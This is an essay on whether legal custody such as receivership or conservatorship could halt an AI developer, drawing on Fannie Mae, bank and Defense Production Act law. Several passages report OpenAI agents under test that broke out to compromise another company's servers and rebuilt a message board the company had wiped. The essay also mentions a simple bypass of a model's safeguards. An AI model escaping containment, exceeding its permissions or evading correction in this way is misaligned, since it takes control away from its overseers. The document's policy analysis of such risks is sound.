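# Receivership and conservatorship as ways for a state to halt an AI project

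## What it means for the state to take custody of a company

When a company is placed in custody, the law puts an outsider in control of it in place of its owners and managers. The outsider, known generally as a custodian, may be a government agency, a court's appointee or a private professional, and the job may be to rehabilitate the company, sell it or close it. A conservator is a custodian whose job is to preserve a company and carry on its business. A receiver is a custodian who takes over a company or its assets, usually to wind them up or to deal with them as a court orders.

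Governments and courts have put custodians in charge of failing banks, mortgage companies, insolvent manufacturers and, in wartime, firms that belonged to enemy nationals. No American agency is known to have done this to an AI developer. Whether custody could halt an AI project is an open question, because the custodian would have to stop the research and keep the company's models from leaking, without turning the project into a government one.

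The question became practical in 2026. In February the Department of War threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry, against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models (the blogger jhallard, *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*). In July AI systems that OpenAI was testing broke out and compromised another company's servers, and in September the heads of the largest developers said that the pace was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, *Who Can Say No?*, 2026). Congress has passed no law on who may order an AI system to stop, and *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes this gap in detail.

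### Control without ownership

Ordinary corporate law often separates owning a company from controlling it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and elect a majority of its directors. Anthropic's founders will hold, through a company of their own, a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Neither that share nor the trust's shares carry economic rights. An investor could put billions into Anthropic and have very little say in what it does.

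Custody separates ownership of a company from control of it by force of law. The shareholders keep their shares, and with them a claim on whatever the company is worth when the custody ends. Until then, the custodian takes over the shareholders' power to elect directors and the directors' power to hire and instruct managers.

Nationalization goes further, since the state becomes the owner. It takes the shares or the assets, owes compensation for them, and then keeps the profits and the models. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* places formal seizure at the far end of a range of controls, and argues that the word "nationalization" hides more precise questions about who holds a system, who may release it and who has final authority over it. A government can also own part of a company without running it, as it might if it took the stakes in AI developers discussed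 in SiliconANGLE's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (June 2026).

Regulation gives a company's managers rules to follow but leaves its ownership and control unchanged. A stop order is narrower: the government orders the company to stop a particular activity, as with the export-control directive of June 2026 that barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. The owners and managers remain in charge and work out how to comply. A government may also put a monitor into the company, an outsider who observes and reports while the managers keep running it.

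Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and observe that different people hold these powers today. The companies build and make the decisions, while independent evaluators can examine the work and give warnings but cannot stop anything. A custodian would hold all three powers. This makes custody attractive as a way to halt a project, but also dangerous, because a custodian who can order a training run to stop can also order one to start.

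Custody gives the state legal authority over a company, but the custodian still has to find the technical means to stop its systems. Perez had two language models code about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm under a protocol fixed in advance. In roughly eighty percent of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, economic and informational harms had mostly continued for lack of legal or institutional authority, while the main obstacle with agentic systems, which act on computers and in the world with little supervision, was a lack of technical means. These proportions should be treated with some caution because language models did the coding.

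### Three forms of custody already in American law

When a bank fails, the authority that chartered it closes it and appoints the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the agency that insures deposits, as receiver. The agency takes over everything the bank has, along with the powers of its directors, officers and shareholders. It typically sells the deposits and the better loans to a healthy bank and pays creditors from the rest, in an order set by statute. Shareholders come last and mostly get nothing. The old bank ceases to exist, though its insured depositors may see little disruption.

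Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are shareholder-owned companies that buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee them. In September 2008, when both were near collapse, their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, became their conservator under a statute passed that summer, 12 U.S.C. 4617. The statute allows a conservator or receiver to be appointed for "reorganizing, rehabilitating, or winding up" such a company. The agency took over the powers of the boards and the shareholders, while the companies continued to buy mortgages. The shareholders kept their shares, but the Treasury took preferred stock and the right to buy most of the common stock in return for its support. Both companies were still in conservatorship seventeen years later.

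Bankruptcy exists mainly to sort out a company's debts. The company usually starts the case, though unpaid creditors can force one. Once the case begins, the company's property becomes an estate set aside for the creditors, and no single creditor may seize any of it. A bankruptcy trustee, who runs or sells the estate for the creditors' benefit, may break the company up. Alternatively, the company may reorganize and survive as a going concern, a business that keeps operating and is therefore usually worth more than its assets sold separately. In a reorganization, the existing managers normally stay on under the court's supervision, unless the judge finds cause, such as fraud or gross mismanagement, to replace them with a trustee.

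Congress designed all three mainly for companies in financial trouble, but a leading AI developer may not be in trouble. Anthropic made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*.

### What an AI developer consists of

Unlike a bank, whose custodian takes over loans, deposits and branches, an AI developer holds its most valuable asset in files. These files contain the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. Copying leaves the original in place, so a custodian can hold the weights securely while someone else runs the model from a copy. The developer also has code that prepares data, trains new models and serves the finished ones to customers.

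An AI company's computers mostly belong to other companies, so a custodian would depend on those suppliers from the start. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. It can end most of its large contracts only if the supplier fails to perform, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reported. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also have their own interests, since they sell Anthropic computing power, resell its models and compete with it.

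The company's staff also have a good deal of know-how that nobody has written down. If they leave, a government that wants to use an AI laboratory is slowed down. The Cairo Review makes this point about China, where a nationalized laboratory that lost its best researchers could fall behind. A custodian who only wants development to stop has little reason to worry about the company falling behind, but much more reason to worry about many of its researchers joining a competitor at once.

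A state that takes custody of an AI company also takes over its running agents, which have no counterpart in a bank. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks of many steps on a computer, such as writing code or launching experiments. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at the evaluation group Apollo Research, collects what developers have disclosed about their agents. By Anthropic's own count, it had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of those. People still set the broad direction of research and approve large decisions, such as a costly training run or a release, but Anthropic's measurements also show that the share of research and development work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1%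 in February to 26% in August.

The law of custody rests on the assumption that whoever commands the officers and employees commands the company. With 30,000 agents at work, that is only partly true. Sending every researcher home would slow the work, since Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond, but it would not stop the agents that need no response. Agents can also rebuild what has been removed. In the OpenAI case, Rosenbacke and colleagues write, the company wiped a message board that its agents had set up without permission, and the agents built another within days of the tests restarting.

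The last part is the customers. Hindustan Times reported that nearly 12,000 organizations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, and about 250 spend $10 million or more. These customers have built the models into their own work, so any interruption to the service has effects well beyond the company.

### A development freeze and a full freeze

"Halting" such a company can mean a development freeze or a full freeze. In a development freeze, training and research on new models stop, while existing models stay in service. In a full freeze, all use of the models also stops, and the custodian keeps the weights secure.

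A development freeze lets the company keep serving customers and earning revenue, which a full freeze would end on the first day. A full freeze is fairly easy for a custodian to describe and check, because nothing should be running. A development freeze requires someone to tell permitted work from forbidden work, and AI developers do not physically separate the two. Anthropic manages its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads," according to the filing that Tom's Hardware examined, and does not disclose how it divides that resource between training, research and customers. The custodian would need people who can examine a running job and tell whether it is permitted.

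It is not always clear whether a development freeze should cover a piece of work. If a customer discovers a way around a model's safeguards, the usual repair is to train a new filter, but the freeze forbids training. A sensible freeze would make an exception for this repair, but then somebody must judge each request, and a request to improve safety can be hard to tell from a request to improve the model.

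A development freeze also leaves open what to do with models that are finished but unreleased. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, pointed out in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that such models could be misused inside the company or leak to adversaries. They may well be the company's most capable models, and because they are not in service, the freeze does not oblige the custodian to keep them running. The natural reading of the freeze is that the custodian would lock them away while the released models continue to run. This would also deprive the staff, and the agents built on those models, of the tools they use for much of their work.

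A development freeze addresses the worry that the next model will be dangerous, and its drawbacks are tolerable. If the worry is about a model that already exists, a full freeze is necessary, at least for that model.

### Five tests and an example firm

A form of custody that suits a failed bank may be useless for halting an AI project, so each legal form needs to be judged for that purpose, using five tests.

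1. Control comes fast enough. Someone who expects to lose control of the company can copy weights in advance, and agents work through the night, so weeks of notice may defeat the purpose.
2. Development actually stops, including the part that agents carry on without anyone's instruction.
3. Weights and know-how do not escape, whether through theft, through a sale of assets or through staff who leave for a rival.
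4. The custodian does not use the systems for its own ends. A government is hardly a neutral party, given that the American military and intelligence agencies want access to the best models. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* adds a domestic worry, that an administration could turn loosely drawn powers against a company whose models it considers "too woke" or biased.
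5. The arrangement survives a challenge in court, somebody can pay for it, and there is a way to end it.

The tests conflict. Letting an agency act without first asking a judge makes a takeover faster but also easier to misuse. A custodian who can pay the bills only by selling assets may have to sell the ones that should stay secured.

To keep the comparison concrete, it helps to apply every legal form to the same company. The example firm is invented. It develops AI models in the United States and has the following features:

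| Feature | Example firm (invented) |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $30 billion a year |
| Compute contracts | $24 billion a year, half of it for training |
| Staff | 4,000 people at $500,000 each, or $2 billion a year |
| Model weights | Stored with three cloud providers |
| Agents running | 20,000 |

Computing and staff together cost $26 billion, which leaves $4 billion for everything else. These numbers are round but plausible. The firm takes in $7.5 million per employee, against the $6.6 million that Mint gives for Anthropic over twelve months, and it runs two-thirds as many agents as Anthropic did in August. It spends 80% of its revenue on computing, while Anthropic spent about 55% on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 ($8.95 billion of $16.29 billion, according to Tom's Hardware). Anthropic's share may rise, because its five largest computing deals would cost an estimated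 $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, more than twice its annual revenue at the second quarter's pace. The example is also conservative about how much computing a development freeze would idle, since the firm devotes half of its computing to training, while at Anthropic at least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of its models.

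## Choosing between a conservator and a receiver

Before anyone takes over the example firm, somebody has to decide what the custodian is there to do. The statute for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 12 U.S.C. 4617, illustrates the choice well because it covers both roles, conservator and receiver. The director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) picks one, and the agency then does the job.

### The two mandates in the statute

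Most of the agency's powers are the same in both roles. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority over critically undercapitalized regulated entities*, the agency immediately acquires every right and power of the company and its shareholders, directors and officers. It may operate the company, collect money owed to the company, "preserve and conserve" its property and sell any asset without consent. It may also repudiate a contract it finds burdensome, which ends the contract and leaves the other side a claim for damages.

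Two neighboring paragraphs set out the agency's powers in each role. As conservator, the agency "may" take action that is "necessary to put the regulated entity in a sound and solvent condition" and "appropriate to carry on the business" and preserve the company's property. As receiver, it "shall place the regulated entity in liquidation" and turn the assets into money. A receiver has some choice of method, and may sell the assets or move them to a temporary successor company, but it must liquidate.

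A conservatorship can also turn into a receivership against the director's wishes. If a company's debts have exceeded its assets, or it has generally failed to pay its debts, for 60 days, the director must appoint a receiver, which immediately ends the conservatorship. Shareholders and creditors then lose every claim on the company except the right to payment.

Congress modeled these powers on those of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Institution Insolvency* describes the two sets of powers as substantially parallel, but the bank version, 12 U.S.C. 1821, differs in a few ways that matter here.

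| | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac (section 4617) | Insured banks (section 1821) |
|---|---|---|
| Conservator | "May" make the company sound and solvent and carry on its business | Same wording |
| Receiver | "Shall" liquidate | "May" liquidate, with regard to local credit conditions |
| Whose interests may guide the custodian | The company's or the agency's | The bank's, its depositors' or the FDIC's |
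| Change from conservator to receiver | Ends the conservatorship at once | For some state-chartered banks, needs no notice or hearing |

As written, the law gives a bank receiver more freedom to wait. For some state-chartered banks, the receiver may also make "any other disposition of any matter" that it thinks best for the bank, the depositors and the FDIC. But the specific powers in the section are to sell assets, merge the bank or move its business to a new one. A receiver could rely on the word "may" to hold out for a better price, but would struggle to justify never selling.

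### Why the government chose conservatorship in 2008

Congress had passed section 4617 only weeks before FHFA used it. Until then, according to the Congressional Research Service, no statute clearly covered the insolvency of Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were too large to liquidate safely. They had $5.4 trillion of debt and guaranteed securities outstanding, as much as the publicly held debt of the United States, and their share of new mortgages had passed 80% earlier that year, according to the *Statement of FHFA Director James B. Lockhart* (2008). A receiver would have had to start winding them up in the middle of a housing crash. In *Statement on the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Corporations*, Bush (2008) said the companies posed an unacceptable risk to the wider financial system and the economy.

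Both companies had met their capital requirements when last measured, on June 30, but Lockhart used his discretion to class them as undercapitalized anyway, citing the market's fall in late July and August, according to FHFA's announcement. His reasons for the takeover also included the companies' inability to raise money on normal terms and their importance to the mortgage market. He described conservatorship as a way to stabilize a troubled institution and return it to normal business. In a statement published by FHFA, he promised that the agency would operate the companies "until they are stabilized," but gave no date.

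The Treasury made this possible by agreeing to cover any shortfall between each company's assets and its debts, at first up to $100 billion per company. In return, it received senior preferred stock, which ranks ahead of the other shares for payment. The two companies eventually drew about $191 billion. They have since paid the Treasury more than that, but the payments counted as dividends and left its original claim in place. From 2013 the dividend took nearly all their profits. The FHFA conceded on an older web page that the companies could not rebuild their capital on these terms and that long-term conservatorship was "not sustainable."

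The terms have since changed. The companies may now keep their earnings, but in return the Treasury's claim grows with their net worth. That claim had reached roughly $388 billion by October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Points To Recent Court Ruling And 2027–28 Ownership Review*. Fannie Mae reports that its net worth was $109 billion at the end of 2025, after 14 profitable years in a row. So the more the companies recover, the more it would cost the other shareholders to settle with the government.

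Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are still in conservatorship after eighteen years, and both are profitable. Fannie Mae reported net income of $4.2 billion for the third quarter (Fannie Mae, 2026), and Freddie Mac earned $3.8 billion in the second (Once, 2026). In June, analysts expected privatization to be delayed further because FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, had also become intelligence chief (Martinez, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in October that the administration expected to deal with the companies' ownership in 2027 or 2028. By mid-November the push to privatize them had collapsed, according to Pascus (2026).

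In 2008, conservatorship did what the government needed by keeping the companies in business and buying mortgages. That makes it a poor precedent for a custodian whose job is to stop a business. The arrangement was also supposed to end when the companies returned to profit, but they have returned to profit and it continues.

### The example firm under each mandate

Section 4617 does not apply to AI developers. Suppose Congress passed a law for them with the same wording, and the agency in charge took over the example firm, which has $30 billion in revenue, $24 billion in computing contracts and 20,000 running agents.

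A conservator would start by protecting the firm's revenue. Customers pay for access to its models, so carrying on the business means keeping those models in service. Customers also expect better models every few months and can move to a competitor if none arrive. Within a year or so, a conservator doing its job properly would probably conclude that a sound AI company needs a successor to its current model, and would pay to train one. Development would then continue under the state's control.

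A full freeze would fit this mandate even less well. Revenue would stop on the first day, and if the firm spends everything it earns, about $4.9 billion of bills would fall due in 60 days. Unless the firm had reserves of that size or the Treasury paid, it would stop paying its debts, and after 60 days the director would have to appoint a receiver. The conservator would then have to hand over the models it had locked away for safety to a receiver with a duty to sell them.

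The weights would be worth far more than anything else the firm owned, since the computers mostly belong to suppliers and the staff can leave. The statute requires the agency to get the highest present value from any sale, to ensure "adequate competition" among bidders and to treat them fairly and consistently. The most likely bidders are rival developers and the three cloud providers that already store the weights. A receiver could hardly reject a bidder for planning to resume training, since that plan is what makes the weights valuable to the bidder.

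The auction itself would be risky. Serious bidders would want to test the models before paying, and each test would give more people access to a dangerous system. Weights are also easy to copy, so the receiver might raise the most money by selling copies to several buyers. A cautious receiver could sell the office leases first and the most capable model last, but each month of delay would probably lower the model's price, which the receiver has a duty to maximize.

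### Whether a conservator could simply stop work

A government lawyer might reply that this view of the conservator's job is too narrow. Under the statute, the conservator "may" carry on the business but isn't required to, and the power to "preserve and conserve" property is listed separately from the power to operate the company. The agency may also take any action the section authorizes that it considers in the best interests of the company "or the Agency," a phrase the Supreme Court read broadly in Collins v. Yellen.

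Conservators cut back risky activities. In the first years after 2008, FHFA concentrated on reducing losses and operational and credit risk at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Canceling a training run that might produce a dangerous model seems similar.

The example firm's accounts also support this argument at first. Half of its spending on computing contracts, or $12 billion a year, goes to training. If the conservator could repudiate the training contracts, annual costs would fall from $30 billion to $18 billion, before any damages owed to the suppliers. The statute limits those damages to direct losses and excludes lost profits, so a development freeze would for a while make the firm more solvent than it had ever been.

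How long this lasted would depend on the customers. If revenue fell by a quarter each year as competitors released better models, it would be $22.5 billion in the first year and about $16.9 billion in the second, by which time the firm would be losing money. The conservator would then have to restart training, find money elsewhere or prepare for receivership.

The wording probably allows a development freeze of a year or two if it is presented as part of a rescue, but a full freeze is much harder to justify. "May" gives the conservator a choice of actions, but the paragraph still lists their purposes, and shutting down the whole business neither makes it solvent nor carries it on. "Preserve and conserve" also supports a full freeze less than it seems to, because model weights can lose their market value even while the file sits intact in storage. Shareholders would say that a conservator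 who kept the file but lost its value had preserved very little.

A more basic problem would remain even if a court accepted the government's reading in full, because a conservator who may stop work may also restart it. If a new director took office and wanted to develop the next model, the statute would give nobody grounds to object. The statute also frees the agency, when acting as conservator, from direction by any other agency, so a separate AI safety office could ask it to continue the freeze but could not require it to. To make a halt dependable, a state needs to impose a duty to stop, which neither mandate contains.

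### Drafting a third mandate

A third mandate would order the custodian to hold and secure the models without operating or selling them. The six clauses here are an invented draft of that mandate. They don't cover who may appoint the custodian or on what grounds, and they borrow from section 4617 where useful.

> 1. The custodian shall keep the covered assets secure and out of use. It may exercise the powers of the company's directors and officers for that purpose only.

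The word "shall" makes the halt mandatory. The custodian still needs the directors' powers, because somebody has to order 20,000 agents to stop and tell staff to surrender their access. But the clause leaves out the duty to restore solvency and the freedom to act in the agency's own interests, which are the two easiest justifications for restarting work. Section 4617 already has a similar provision that lets a court, at a conservator's or receiver's request, place a person's assets under the court's control and appoint a trustee "to hold such assets." Congress could adapt that wording, although the trustee there is a temporary measure to keep property from disappearing.

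> 2. "Covered assets" means the weights of every model the company has trained or begun to train, all copies of those weights, and the code and data used to train models.

This definition includes partly trained models, which the company could otherwise finish, and copies held by others (in the example firm's case, the three cloud providers). It excludes the offices, cash and customer contracts, which the company's managers, or a conservator working alongside the holding custodian, could continue to look after. The definition would need more work. For instance, it does not mention a researcher's notes on how to train the next model, which may be worth as much as the code.

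> 3. Nobody shall run, train or alter a covered model, or use covered assets to train a new one. The order of appointment may list released models that can stay in service unaltered. A court may permit a particular repair or safety test for a fixed time.

The same law can impose a full freeze if the list is empty, or a development freeze if the list names the firm's released models. The word "unaltered" is needed because a company could otherwise keep improving a released model under its old name.

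The last sentence is the weakest part of the clause, but it is hard to omit. Someone may need to repair a safeguard, and the government may need to test a frozen model before deciding whether anyone can use it. Each exception means running or changing systems that the custodian is supposed to keep idle and unchanged. Having a court decide these requests would make exceptions slower and more visible, though the judge would need expert help to tell a repair from an upgrade. A law might also let the custodian switch off a faulty model without permission.

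> 4. The custodian shall not sell, pledge or hand over covered assets to anyone, including another government agency.

As conservator or receiver, FHFA may sell any asset without consent, and any sale must aim for the best return. This clause removes that power, so the duty to maximize the price never applies. The clause includes other government agencies because a military or intelligence agency might otherwise ask for a copy and describe the transfer as something other than a sale. It includes "pledge" because a lender would have a claim to the weights if the custodian borrowed against them and defaulted.

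> 5. While the order lasts, no creditor may seize covered assets, and unpaid debts do not require the appointment of a receiver. Any conservator or receiver of the rest of the company takes it without the covered assets.

Without this clause, a full freeze would lead to a sale under the 60-day rule. Section 4617 is a partial precedent for protecting particular property. Mortgages that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac holds in trust are not available to its general creditors, and a conservator or receiver must hold them for their beneficial owners.

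The precedent is limited because those mortgages never belonged to the company's creditors in any sense, while the weights belong to the example firm, and its lenders may have counted on them for repayment. Congress can put the weights out of the lenders' reach, but the lenders will want to know who will cover their loss. The government would do better to decide that before the takeover than leave it to the first lawsuit.

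> 6. The Treasury shall pay the cost of holding the covered assets. The order ends after 180 days unless a court renews it on fresh evidence. When it ends, the custodian shall return the covered assets to the company or, if the company has failed, ask the court what to do with them.

The Treasury's promise of money kept the 2008 conservatorships going, and a custodian who cannot sell anything needs such a promise even more. The draft makes the state pay for storage and security, which gives the state some reason not to prolong the halt needlessly, but it does not make the Treasury cover the firm's $24 billion of computing contracts. The custodian would need the power to repudiate the contracts it had no use for, as section 4617 already provides, while keeping those that paid for secure storage.

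The time limit is meant to prevent an open-ended hold like the conservatorship of the mortgage companies, which Lockhart said would last "until they are stabilized" and which has now lasted eighteen years. The choice of 180 days is arbitrary, but a fixed date forces the government to come back with evidence. If the government missed the deadline or argued its case badly, however, the custodian would have to return a dangerous model to people who were free to run it, a danger the mortgage companies never posed. Congress could instead keep the hold in place until a court ended it, which would be safer if the model was dangerous but much worse for the owners if it was not.

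## Finding the legal authority and setting the trigger

The draft mandate leaves open who may appoint the custodian and on what grounds. Today no federal official could appoint one over the example firm, which is American-owned and solvent. The president can seize foreign property in some emergencies, and a court can appoint a receiver when someone with a claim against a company asks for one. Neither is a general power to take over a firm like this one because its product looks dangerous.

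### Laws for banks and other financial companies

Under the banking statute, the FDIC can become receiver only of a bank or savings institution whose deposits it insures. FHFA's powers cover a "regulated entity," which means Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or one of the Federal Home Loan Banks, regional banks that lend to other lenders. An AI developer is none of these, and an agency cannot make it one by regulation.

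Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 covers more companies. Congress passed it after the collapse of Lehman Brothers, an investment bank that the FDIC had no power to take over. It lets the Treasury secretary put a failing "financial company" into FDIC receivership. Broadly, a company that is not already under bank-style supervision qualifies only if at least 85% of its revenue comes from financial activities. For the example firm, that would be $25.5 billion of its $30 billion in revenue. The Federal Reserve treats processing financial data as a financial activity, so the government might count some of what banks pay the firm, but it could hardly count what other customers pay for help with writing code.

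A company that passed this test would also have to be in default or in danger of default, and its failure would have to threaten the country's financial stability. The FDIC would then have to liquidate the company, which for an AI developer would mean selling the models.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 to supply the Korean War. Three of its original seven parts, or titles, survive, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The act no longer permits seizure. Title II gave the government power to requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

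Title I of the Defense Production Act still lets the president compel companies to act. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, separates a routine power from two much broader ones. The routine power is to move a defense order to the front of a company's queue. The broader powers are to require a company to accept a contract and to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president thinks necessary for national defense. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who found that the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

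The February threat against Anthropic was about the supply of Claude, which the Pentagon wanted without the contract terms that rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favors the government on that demand. He considers an order to retrain the model much harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product, and by default a company may reject an order for something it does not supply.

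To stop research, a government would have to use the allocation power in reverse, to take resources away from it. It could order the three cloud providers to give the example firm's training computers to a defense project, much as the government once rationed aluminum and copper. Training would stop for lack of computers, but the firm's managers would still hold the weights and could look for computers elsewhere. A court might also reject the order, since the Supreme Court has grown skeptical of agencies that claim vast powers from ambiguous wording.

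The act may be more useful as a threat. Rozenshtein points out that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behavior. A government could use a similar threat to press a company to pause or accept an outside custodian.

Even this authority is temporary. Most of the act was due to expire on September 30, 2026. An August draft of a stopgap spending law from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension. The law President Trump signed on September 2 generally runs to December 11, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reported that Trump used the act on October 22 for oil production, so the extension was evidently enacted. A pending bill would renew the act for five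 years but add conditions on the use of Title I, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

### Presidential power and the steel mills

Without a statute, a president would have to claim that the Constitution itself allows the takeover. President Truman tried this during the Korean War. On April 8, 1952, hours before a national steel strike was due to begin, he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the United States.

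A district judge blocked the seizure on April 30, and an appeals court suspended his order the same day. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* on June 2, after the government had held the mills for 55 days. The steelworkers then went on strike for about seven weeks.

Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Two statutes then allowed seizures, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. It called the procedure in one of them, Title II of the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming." In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected seizure as a remedy for strikes. Black also rejected the argument that command of the armed forces lets a president take private property to keep production going.

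Courts have since relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He argued that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized an action, less certain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it.

A government lawyer would put an AI takeover in the uncertain zone, since Congress has passed no law on who may stop an AI system. The lawyer could draw some support from Justice Tom Clark, who voted against Truman but thought a president could act in a grave emergency if Congress had laid down no procedure for it. The company would reply that Congress did consider the matter, because it let the requisition power lapse a year after *Youngstown* and has created custodians for banks and mortgage companies but not for technology companies. The company probably has the better argument against a takeover lasting months. The outcome is harder to predict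 if the government steps in for a few days while the company's systems are attacking someone.

Even the seizures that Congress authorized are poor models for a halt. The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 let the president take over plants needed for the war when a strike interrupted their work. The government had to return a plant within 60 days of restoring its productive efficiency.

The Selective Service Act of 1948, which is still in force, contains a related power. If a company refuses to fill certain orders for the armed forces, the president may take possession of its plant and run it to produce what the government needs. To use this power against the example firm, the government would have to place an order and be refused, and a court would have to accept that an AI model counts as an article or material. The government would then have authority to run the firm in order to fill the order,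 so a custodian who shut the plant down would defeat the law's purpose.

### Which grounds for custody carry over

Congress could write a new law, using the triggers in the mortgage companies' statute as a starting point. That statute lists twelve grounds on which FHFA's director may appoint a conservator or receiver.

| Ground | Needs financial trouble? | Use against an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
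| (A) Assets are less than debts | Yes | Only if insolvent |
| (B) Illegal or unsafe practices have dissipated assets or earnings | Yes | Only after heavy losses |
| (C) Unsafe or unsound condition to do business | No | Yes, if Congress redefines "unsafe" |
| (D) Willful violation of a final cease-and-desist order | No | Yes, once an agency can issue such orders |
| (E) Concealment of records or assets, or refusal of inspection | No | Yes, once someone has a right to inspect |
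| (F) Likely inability to pay debts | Yes | Only if failing |
| (G) Losses that will use up its capital | Yes | Only if failing |
| (H) Violations or unsafe practices likely to weaken the company | Mostly | Doubtful |
| (I) Consent of the board or shareholders | No | Yes |
| (J) Undercapitalized, with no adequate recovery | Yes | None, without a capital requirement |
| (K) Critically undercapitalized | Yes | None, without a capital requirement |
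| (L) Conviction for money laundering or related crimes | No | Only as a model for other crimes |

In financial law, "unsafe or unsound condition", the ground that seems to fit AI most naturally, refers mainly to danger to the institution and to whoever would cover its losses. A highly profitable developer would be safe by that standard even if its model could break into power stations. Congress would have to write a ground based on danger to the public and specify how much danger is required and who decides.

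Concealment and refusal of inspection carry over much better, because the government can prove them without proving that a model is dangerous. No federal law now gives examiners a general right to inspect AI developers, so Congress would have to create that right first. These grounds would still not cover a company that showed examiners everything and carried on with dangerous work.

Violation of a cease-and-desist order has a similar gap as a trigger, since some agency must first have the power to issue the order. The order must also be final, so a company could keep training while it contested the order. An AI version would therefore need to cover violations of temporary orders too.

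Boards do sometimes consent, as those of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both did in 2008. The statute protects directors who consent in good faith from lawsuits by shareholders and creditors. An AI developer's board might want the same protection if it believed that development should stop but feared being sued for stopping it. But a government could also extract consent with the kind of threat that Hegseth made.

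The managers of an AI developer may be willing to stop their systems but unable to, as when OpenAI's agents rebuilt the message board that the company had wiped. The list omits this ground, but an AI law could usefully add it and treat inability to stop a system like inability to pay debts.

### What an AI trigger would measure

A bank supervisor can compare a bank's capital with a required minimum. No similar measure exists for the danger of an AI model, so a law would have to rely on rougher ones.

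Computing power and spending are the easiest to measure. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposes rules for developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* uses these thresholds only to determine which companies the rules cover, and would require the regulator to update the computing threshold regularly.

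A trigger set at a fixed number can become outdated quickly. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give the example of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. A few months after the governor vetoed the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model that a $100 million trigger would have missed, because the final training run of its base model apparently cost less than $6 million.

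Tests of what a model can do come closer to the actual concern. ARI lists five areas of risk: chemical, biological and similar weapons; offensive hacking; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and autonomy, including loss of human control. Developers would have to set thresholds in each area, based on a model's behavior or test results, and say what they will do when a model crosses one. But a model can cross a threshold and still be well guarded. If capability alone triggered custody, every leading developer might qualify at once.

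A trigger can also depend on how well the company's safeguards work. The government tried this in June without a written standard. On June 12, the Commerce Department put two Claude models under export controls (Dasgupta, 2026, *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive*). Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* that Amazon had found a way around the safeguards of one of them, Fable 5. Anthropic said that the methods were simple and that similar ones worked on other companies' models, but it shut off both models for all customers. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

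In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), an administration official gave a different reason, saying that the company's reaction to the government's concerns had led to the controls. This makes it hard to tell whether the trigger was the flaw, its seriousness or the company's attitude, so another developer could not have worked out how to avoid the same order.

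A law could set separate tests for stopping the work and for appointing a custodian. Evidence of severe danger would justify ordering the work to stop. Appointing a custodian would also require reason to think that the managers would not or could not stop it themselves, such as concealment, disobedience or loss of control over their own agents. This would keep the government from taking over a company that had built a dangerous model but locked it away when told to.

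### The costs of acting too early or too late

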